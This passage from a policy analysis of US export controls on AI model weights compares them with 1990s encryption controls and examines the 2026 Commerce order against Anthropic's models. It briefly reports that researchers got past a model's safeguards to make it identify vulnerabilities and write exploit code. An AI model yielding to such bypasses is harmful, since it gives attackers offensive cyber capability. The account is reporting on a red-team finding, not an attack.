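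The press release did not change the law. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 that the announcement was not a final action it could review under the act. The decision, as reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), also gives the Commerce Department's position that the framework would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed the formal process.

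For eighteen months, ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations but BIS did not apply it. Companies that exported covered weights in that period relied on BIS's promise not to enforce it, which BIS could have withdrawn, and Pillsbury observes that they had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the government used a letter to stop foreign access to Anthropic's models.

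BIS made one earlier attempt at a replacement, sending a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The official description referred to rescinding "portions" of the 2025 framework, so it was unclear whether the entry for weights would survive. BIS had withdrawn the draft by mid-March, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In a review written mid-year, Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described the diffusion rule as unenforced and not formally rescinded.

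BIS formally ended the January 2025 rule through an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. It released the new rule in mid-November 2026, and the rule was published and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) gives the Federal Register citation. BIS stated in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. BIS removed ECCN 4E091 along with the provision on weights made abroad and the exception for listed countries, according to Holland & Knight.

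BIS does not appear to have replaced the entry for weights. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists four main changes in the new rule. Three concern chips and the data centres that use them, and the fourth is the rescission. BIS (2026) also presented the rule as a measure on chips and servers, and did not mention weights in its announcement. The agency will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still add a replacement.

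American developers can send closed frontier weights abroad without the licence that the 2025 rule would have required worldwide. Older restrictions on sanctioned countries, companies on export-control lists and military uses presumably still apply to US-origin weights, and BIS can still write to a single developer and require it to seek a licence.

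## What did export controls on encryption software achieve?

US export controls kept strong encryption out of most ordinary software abroad for much of the 1990s, but people who looked for it could still get it. These controls are the closest precedent for a control on model weights, because an encryption program is also a file that anyone can copy and that developers in many countries can produce. The United States relaxed the controls in January 2000.

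Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals decision on the export controls, reproduces a statement by a US State Department official that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information from the United States. The department therefore classed encryption programs as munitions and required a license to export them.

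### Export-grade software and PGP

Until late 1996 the munitions rules covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Many American companies sold a strong version at home and a weaker "export-grade" version abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possible values, which a computer that tries a billion keys a second can test in 18 minutes. The same computer would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and about 10<sup>22</sup> years for a 128-bit key.

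In 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. For the next two years, the department's rules let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop versions with "recovery" features, which would let someone other than the user obtain the key.

The rules treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 officials decided that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs needed no export licence, but that a diskette holding the same programs did. The Commerce Department kept this distinction, though it reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer.

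The rules had already done little to stop a free program from leaving the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption for email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. PGP's supporters later printed its source code as books and shipped them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

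The investigation did nothing about the copies already abroad, but the threat of prosecution affected other people. The Ninth Circuit's opinion mentions a law professor, Peter Junger, who said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

### Foreign competitors

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods, usually with keys of 112 bits or longer. The United Kingdom had the most, with 139, and Germany had 104. The researchers judged foreign products as good on average as American ones.

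Entrust developed its encryption software in Canada and exported it from there. Data Fellows, in Finland, sold products with encryption of 128 bits or more in over 100 countries, and its customers included NASA and the US Air Force. Baltimore Technologies, a British and Irish company, sold a program that worked around the weak encryption in export-grade browsers by sending their traffic through its own 128-bit software.

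The German company Brokat owed much of its growth to the American controls. According to a government advisory committee whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, Brokat entered online banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It later won half of the European market. Its rise is evidence that foreign developers change their plans when another country restricts its own developers.

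The count should be read with some caution because Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby group, paid for part of the research, and Hoffman and colleagues counted products without measuring how many people used them. Only about a fifth of the products were on their list of strong ones. They also summarise a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than labelled.

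The same study found that every major producing country controlled encryption exports to some extent, but controls outside the United States were loose enough for companies like Brokat to sell strong products. Few countries restricted the use of encryption at home, and the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) described a general trend towards relaxation.

A National Research Council committee had already concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that US policy should promote the use of encryption. As Hoffman and colleagues recount, the committee considered widespread use inevitable in the long run and on balance beneficial. But it recommended gradually relaxing the controls rather than abolishing them, and allowing exports of DES, a standard method with a 56-bit key. It evidently thought that slowing the spread of stronger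 products still had some value. By 1999, Hoffman and colleagues no longer counted ordinary DES as strong.

The government announced a general relaxation of the controls in September 1999 and published the new rules on 14 January 2000. According to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* of the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), the policy was based on a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* claims only that the count of foreign products "arguably" led to the change. Companies had also lobbied for years, and the government had lost an important court case in May 1999.

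### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. He sued in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, a paper about it, or a set of instructions in English.

The case concerned source code, the text of a program as programmers write and read it. Another program, a compiler, translates it into object code, the binary instructions that a computer carries out. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held, by two to one, that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance, which US courts rarely allow.

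The licensing procedure made the government's position worse. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The rules generally exempted published software but not encryption software, so the exemption did not help Bernstein.

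The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. In his dissent, Judge Nelson argued that most people who obtain encryption source code want to use it rather than discuss it, so exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its May opinion in Bernstein's favor (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to the trial judge. She ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, including those in California, where several leading AI developers are based. In *Bernstein v. US Department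 of Justice*, the campaign group EFF nonetheless presents the case as a ruling that source code is speech.

Peter Junger, who taught law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, had more lasting success. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They thought a program's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

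The Sixth Circuit sent the case back so that the trial court could consider the new rules, without deciding whether the controls were constitutional. Its holding on source code still stands in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

### Does the reasoning cover weights?

A developer who wanted to publish weights could cite both decisions. The Sixth Circuit protected a form of expression that most people cannot read. The Ninth Circuit majority rejected the idea that "one drop" of direct function removes constitutional protection. It also pointed out that source code needs a compiler, and weights similarly do nothing until somebody loads them into a program. Researchers also download weights to study how models work, and publishing them lets others check a developer's claims.

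The government's best reply is that nobody wrote the weights and nobody can read them. The Ninth Circuit majority relied on the fact that programmers write source code for other people to understand. An expert who looks at a billion weights learns almost nothing directly. In that respect, weights resemble object code, on which the majority gave no opinion. Researchers do learn from studying weights, but biologists also learn from studying a virus, and that does not make mailing a virus speech.

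The government has the stronger argument about the weights file. It would have a much weaker case for requiring a license for the technical paper and source code that usually accompany a release, because they are close to what Bernstein wanted to publish.

If weights are speech, holdout jurisdictions create a legal problem as well as a practical one. Under the test that the Sixth Circuit took from Supreme Court decisions, the government must show that its rule will "in fact alleviate" real harms "in a direct and material way". That would be hard to show if people could download equally capable weights from China. The government could answer that a delay of several months is a material benefit, or that judges should defer to it on national security. It could also avoid some of the faults in the encryption rules by giving officials a short deadline and applicants a prompt hearing before a judge.

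### Files for printing guns

A dispute over computer files for making guns has raised the question again. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

The company lost its challenge in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". They dismissed the case because the company had not given enough facts about how people used its gun files to express anything, and had declined an earlier chance to add them. They did not decide that the files were purely functional. Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit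 won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the court refused in April to rehear the case.

Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*. On the company's reading, a court in Ohio would first accept that code is speech and then consider what the code does, while a court in New Jersey would require proof of expressive use before applying the First Amendment. An AI developer could probably meet that requirement more easily than Defense Distributed, for example by showing that researchers publish work based on its weights, but a court might still treat the weights as a tool.

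The gun files also show the limits of a restriction by one state. Defense Distributed now screens its customers and refuses people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence, so the law has changed what the company does. But the law cannot undo the millions of downloads that the company says followed its earlier releases.

### Delay and its cost

The encryption controls worked best against people who used whatever software came with their computer. Most of them never installed a separate encryption program, so much of their traffic had only the weak encryption built into their browsers. The 1996 government study also found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Web browsers became common only in the mid-1990s, so the delay for ordinary users abroad was perhaps five years. Some of that delay might have happened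 without the controls, because many customers cared little about security. People with a strong reason to hide their messages could use PGP during the whole period.

It is hard to judge how much intelligence the United States gained, because agencies keep such results secret. The damage to security became easier to see in 2015, when researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam. Browsers and websites begin a secure connection by agreeing on a method of encryption, and many websites still accepted the export-grade methods of the 1990s. Those methods set up the connection with 512-bit numbers, which are much easier to break than a 128-bit message key because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value.

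In both attacks, someone who controlled part of the network, such as a public wifi hotspot, altered the opening messages so that the website used a 512-bit number even though both sides supported stronger ones. The attacker could then break the encryption and read the traffic. FREAK relied on a bug that made some browsers accept the weak number without asking for it, while Logjam exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself. Fifteen years after the government relaxed the controls, the weak methods they had encouraged still endangered users, including Americans.

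A control on weights need not cause the same kind of damage. The January 2025 rule, for example, did not require developers to build a weakened version into everyone's software.

### Where the comparison fails

Encryption software and frontier weights differ in several ways that affect how well a control might work:

- One student wrote Snuffle, and its source code fills fewer than four printed pages. A frontier model needs a large computing cluster, so far fewer countries can produce a substitute. Estonia, Iceland and the Isle of Man all had encryption products by 1999.
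- A programmer who reads a good description of an encryption method can write a working program from it. Somebody who reads a paper about a frontier model still has to pay for the training run. Nor could anyone repeat the trick with PGP's books: at 3,000 characters a page, with two characters for each byte, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill about a billion pages.
- Two people who want to exchange secret messages both need compatible software, so weak browsers helped eavesdroppers even after strong programs became available. A criminal can use a model alone. A control that slows down only ordinary users would therefore do less to prevent misuse of weights than it did to preserve eavesdropping.
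- Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and the government did not claim in *Bernstein* that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. It might make that claim about weights that help people build weapons. Some Supreme Court justices have suggested that a prior restraint is lawful if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, but the government would have to prove it.

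## How far can one state's export law reach weights held or made abroad?

US export law still applies to American weights once they are abroad, but it has little reach over weights that a foreign developer trains and publishes in its own country. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require some US connection, such as a US-origin file, a controlled chip, an American engineer or a company that wants to keep buying American goods. A foreign developer may rely on several of these while training a model but on none when uploading the weights.

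### American weights in foreign models

A US-origin file stays under the EAR wherever it goes. Under the de minimis rule in section 734.4, the EAR also covers a foreign model if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran.

Suppose a laboratory in Zurich licenses closed American weights for $20 million and turns them into a model worth $100 million. Because the American share is 20%, the laboratory could send the model to India without US permission, but it would need permission to send it to Iran. Before sending the model to India, it would have to report its calculation of the American share to BIS.

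The calculation is harder for weights than for machines because further training can slightly change every number in the file, leaving no separate American component to price. BIS could also argue that the result is still the American file, with alterations.

American content counts only if it would itself need a licence for the destination. Published weights are outside the EAR, so a Swiss developer that builds on OpenAI's gpt-oss models adds no controlled American content to its own model. Because BIS deleted the list entry for closed weights in November 2026, they would seldom count either, unless the destination is an embargoed country.

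The deemed-export rule has a counterpart abroad, the deemed re-export rule. It covers the release of controlled US technology in one foreign country to a national of another, as when the Zurich laboratory gives a Chinese engineer on its staff access to American weights. The rule does not stop that engineer from taking general skills to a new employer in Beijing or cover the laboratory's own technology.

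### Weights made on American chips

A foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim jurisdiction over things made abroad with American technology or equipment. In 2020 BIS applied one to Huawei, requiring foreign factories to get a licence before supplying it with chips made using American tools. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying it that September. TSMC had a strong reason to obey because it needed American machines, parts and servicing to run its factories.

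The January 2025 rule applied the same idea to weights. According to National Law Review, section 734.9(l) of the EAR covered weights trained anywhere in the world in a facility built around US-origin AI chips. The provision applied only to weights in ECCN 4E091, which covers the closed frontier models described earlier (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Even so, it would have reached most frontier models trained outside the United States and China, because national AI programmes elsewhere still depend on Nvidia hardware.

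The United States would have had less power over those developers than it had over TSMC. Once a developer has finished training a model, a threat to cut off its chip supply matters only if it plans to train another. A foreign developer could also have escaped the control by publishing its weights. BIS removed the provision in November 2026 with the rest of the rule.

BIS can also attach conditions to the sale of chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review sales of H200-class Nvidia chips to China case by case. According to National Law Review, one condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. BIS can demand this commitment without claiming jurisdiction over the weights, but only where the sale of the chips needs a licence. If the buyer breaks the commitment by publishing the weights, BIS can refuse further chips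 but cannot recover the weights.

### Americans who help foreign developers

Section 744.6 of the EAR requires US persons to get a licence before they "support" certain foreign activities, even when no American product is involved. Support includes ordinary employment and services. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States.

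Restricting the support a state's own people and companies give to work abroad can be a powerful control. In October 2022 BIS restricted American support for advanced chip production in China, and within days American equipment suppliers were pulling staff out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips.

Congress limited the purposes for which BIS can use this power, chiefly to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security and intelligence services. Training a general-purpose model is not on that list. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a May 2025 BIS policy statement on chips used to train AI models warned that Americans might need a licence to help train a model for a Chinese company if they knew the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American who helps a Swiss company train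 and publish a model for civilian use needs no such licence.

### The Entity List

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to put on the Entity List. A majority can add a company, but removal requires a unanimous vote. The committee needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. It does not have to show that the company broke any law, so it could list a foreign developer for a release that was legal in its own country. Proposals to list Chinese laboratories rely on the same standard.

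BIS often refuses the licences that a listed company's suppliers need. For some of these companies, it adds a foreign direct product rule that extends the ban to chips made abroad with American tools.

A listing restricts what the company can receive but not what it publishes. Americans can still download the company's open weights, and the company can download American ones, because published technology is outside the EAR. The company might also try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS issued a rule to cover the affiliates of listed companies but suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

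In July 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS had also added no names since October 2025. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, this was the longest gap since 2008.

### Letters to single companies

BIS can act faster on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The company has to comply once it receives the letter.

On 9 April 2025 BIS required a licence for Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China. According to National Law Review, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the only public record was its filing to investors. Sales resumed in July without any public document. In May 2025 BIS also imposed restrictions by letter on the chip-design companies Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, then withdrew them on 2 July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*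 (2025).

Such letters are fast partly because fewer officials have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

However, a letter can only add a licence requirement for items already subject to the EAR. BIS could write to a Zurich company about its Nvidia chips, but since November 2026 it has had no evident basis for a letter about weights the company trained itself. WilmerHale notes that the new rule on remote access to chips gave BIS another ground for sending letters, but that ground also concerns chips.

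### A model trained in Zurich

Suppose a Swiss company buys 20,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Zurich. It needs no US licence, because BIS does not require one for Switzerland and the company has no parent in a restricted country. If each chip achieves about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in practice, a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 116 days. The company then posts the weights on a public website with no restrictions on their use.

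Nobody has broken a US rule. The chip sale was lawful, and the weights were not made in the US and are not on the control list. If BIS had enforced the January 2025 rule, the company would probably have needed a US licence to send the closed weights privately to a customer in São Paulo, but it could still have published them without one.

Small changes to the facts would create a violation, though usually one that concerns something other than the publication itself.

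| Change to the facts | Who breaks a US rule? | Whom can the United States punish? |
|---|---|---|
| The company hides a Chinese parent when it buys the chips | The company, and the seller if it knew | The seller, if it does business in the United States; the company mainly through the Entity List |
| An American engineer helps to train the model for civilian customers | Nobody | Nobody |
| The engineer knows that the model is for Chinese military intelligence | The engineer | The engineer, who may have assets or family in the United States |
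| The company adapts closed American weights that it received on condition that it would not pass them on | The company | The company, by cutting off further weights, chips and services |

A wilful violation of US export law can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. But US agents need permission to investigate in Zurich, because Swiss law makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without it. A US court can fine the company but may find no assets to seize.

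The United States could put the company on the Entity List even in the original example, where nobody broke a rule. The threat of a listing might persuade the company to keep its next model closed, because the company would need more chips to train that model. A listing would have no effect on copies of the first model. If the company's main business did not depend on American supplies, the threat might not work.

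The United States could also exert control through the website if the company uses an American host, which must obey US law. The exemption for published information currently protects that host. If Congress removed the exemption for weights, the host would have to take the file down or block foreign downloads, but the company could then move the file to a host in another country.

### The letters to Anthropic

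The strongest recent use of export law against an AI company, the order of 12 June 2026, concerned access to two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was not proposing to publish the weights of either model, so the order did not prevent their publication.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

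Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order of 12 June in a letter to Anthropic. In it he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave any foreign national access to either model without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details of the concern.

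The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover.

Anthropic then tested whether the capability in Amazon's report was unusual. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The models it tried included Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot in China, where a letter from Lutnick had no force. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, the government had restricted one source of a capability that people could still get elsewhere.

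On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The order against Fable 5 stayed in place for the time being.

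Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It succeeded more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June said that a licence was "no longer required" for exports, re-exports or deemed exports of either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Some accounts still describe the outcome as a partial reversal, or note that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US institutions. Mythos 5 did still have few users, but Anthropic had offered it only to selected partners from the start. At the end of June the company was still consulting the government about extending access to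 more partners, including some abroad.

The government dropped the licence requirement but kept much of its influence. Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

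OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". President Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but after Anthropic's experience, other developers might not feel free to refuse a government request.

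### Did Commerce have the authority?

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds for the order of 12 June. The first is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorises controls, including interim controls, on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a person that an export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries will get the item.

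Both grounds have some support. ECRA lists notice to a single person as an example of an interim control, so Congress evidently foresaw letters of this general kind. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

It is less clear that BIS could control the models in this way. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

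The order also contradicted BIS's advice, given in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export. Companies had relied on that advice for years. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented because it targeted "the mere usage" of models. ECCN 4E091 would not have supported the order, because it covered only transfers of weights.

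The order's geographical scope was also unusual. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person, including a nurse in Norway and Anthropic's own foreign staff in California. Mayer Brown know of no precedent. The government's best defence is probably that the operator of a hosted service with hundreds of millions of users cannot reliably tell a Norwegian nurse from a Russian intelligence officer.

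Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers under the statute. The order's withdrawal may have left the court little to decide. Such a suit is difficult in any case, because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A court can still consider whether officials acted beyond their powers or violated the Constitution.

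The dispute leaves open whether Commerce could use a similar letter to stop an American developer from publishing weights. Weights are subject to the EAR until they are published, so BIS might argue that the developer needs a licence to upload them. The developer would reply that the EAR let people publish their own unclassified technology without a licence, and that BIS has long treated open weights as published. The developer would also have a stronger free-speech argument than Anthropic's customers had. BIS would have a firmer basis if it first wrote an exception to the publication rule for weights, as it did for some encryption software.

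Mayer Brown suggests a more transparent approach for dangerous models. Once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a temporary entry in the control list's holding category, ECCN 0Y521, so that developers would know in advance which models needed a licence. Under ECRA, rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". BIS quoted this passage when it gave companies four months to prepare for the January 2025 rule.

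### The duty to consider foreign development

Section 4817 does not let officials call any technology "emerging" and control it at once. It establishes a process in which several departments identify the technologies, with a period for public comment. The departments must take three things into account:

1. how far foreign countries have developed the technology
2. how controls would affect its development in the United States
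3. how effective the controls would be at limiting its spread to foreign countries

For open weights, the first and third criteria depend on how soon a holdout jurisdiction could publish an equivalent model. The second criterion might count against a control even if American developers had a long lead.

The duty is weaker than the old rule on foreign availability, which generally required the government to drop a unilateral control once foreign substitutes were available. Under ECRA, officials who have considered foreign development may still impose the control. The State Department is also supposed to seek agreement with other countries by proposing newly identified technologies to the international groups that coordinate export controls. If a group has not accepted a proposal within three years, officials may decide whether national security justifies keeping the American control.

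Commerce does not appear to have completed this process before it wrote to Anthropic. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

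Kessler later confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said it did not need to. His answer is more persuasive for section 744.22(b), which provides for such letters, than for section 4817, under which the departments are supposed to identify a technology before BIS controls it.

### How allies reacted

Allied governments and companies lost access to the models, although nobody had accused them of misuse. At a lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI during the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He argued that it would harm both American AI companies and the economies that build on their products, according to National Law Review. Axios reported that losing the models had also weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

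Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised the government's willingness to abruptly remove America's best models "from all foreign use". He told Axios that it showed decision makers no longer considered the strategy behind their own AI export programme relevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

The order also strengthened the case for open weights as a hedge. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in mid-June, while Fable 5 was unavailable. The timing may have been a coincidence, but the release gave buyers who worried about American models an alternative that Lutnick could not switch off. A government that uses its power over closed models may therefore weaken its influence over open ones.

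### Laws against foreign jurisdiction

Other governments can forbid companies to obey American export rules. In January 2021 China's commerce ministry issued rules against the "unjustified extra-territorial application" of foreign law. They apply when a foreign measure improperly stops Chinese people or companies from doing ordinary business with a third country. An affected Chinese company must report the measure within 30 days, and the ministry can then order people not to comply with it. If a company complies anyway, anyone harmed as a result can sue it for compensation in a Chinese court.

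China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader in one respect. It forbids organisations and individuals to carry out foreign states' "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets those harmed sue.

A Chinese developer that publishes its weights hardly needs these laws, since no court in China would enforce an American penalty against it. They matter more to companies in other countries. Suppose that BIS claims jurisdiction over a Chinese model trained on American chips, and a hosting company in Singapore removes it to avoid American penalties. The developer could sue the host in China, and might win damages if the host has assets there. If the host instead keeps the model online, it risks losing its supply of American chips. Most large hosts would probably fear the United States more, but a host with substantial business in China would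 have a difficult choice.

US allies also have blocking laws. The European Union's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. The statute's list of blocked laws does not include US export controls on technology, so a company in Munich can obey those controls without breaking the statute, but the European Commission can add laws to the list.

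European governments have also resisted American export controls directly. In June 1982 President Reagan extended US controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that used American technology. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to deliver anyway, and the United States punished several of them by cutting off American supplies. Reagan withdrew the controls that November.

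## How close are Chinese open-weight models to the American frontier?

Chinese developers publish weights that roughly match the best closed American models from four to eight months earlier. US law can do little to stop them, so restricting American weights could keep a capability from the public for about that long at most, unless the restriction also slows the Chinese developers.

### Releases since DeepSeek R1

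The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. The model has 671 billion parameters, and its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell it. The American research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. These are its figures for some of the main Chinese releases up to April 2026:

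| Release | Model | Developer | Licence terms | Training operations (estimate) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | Unrestricted | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 142.2 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | Unrestricted | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.8 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Some limits on use | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.6 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | DeepSeek | Unrestricted | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146.5 |
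| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Unrestricted | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148.2 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Unrestricted | – | 151.6 |

Every training estimate in the table is less than 6% of the threshold in the January 2025 US rule.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, also under the MIT licence. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July. Kimi K3 is much larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and has the stricter licence described earlier. By September Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, and on 16 October Epoch ranked it first among open-weight models for cyber capabilities.

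### How researchers measure the lag

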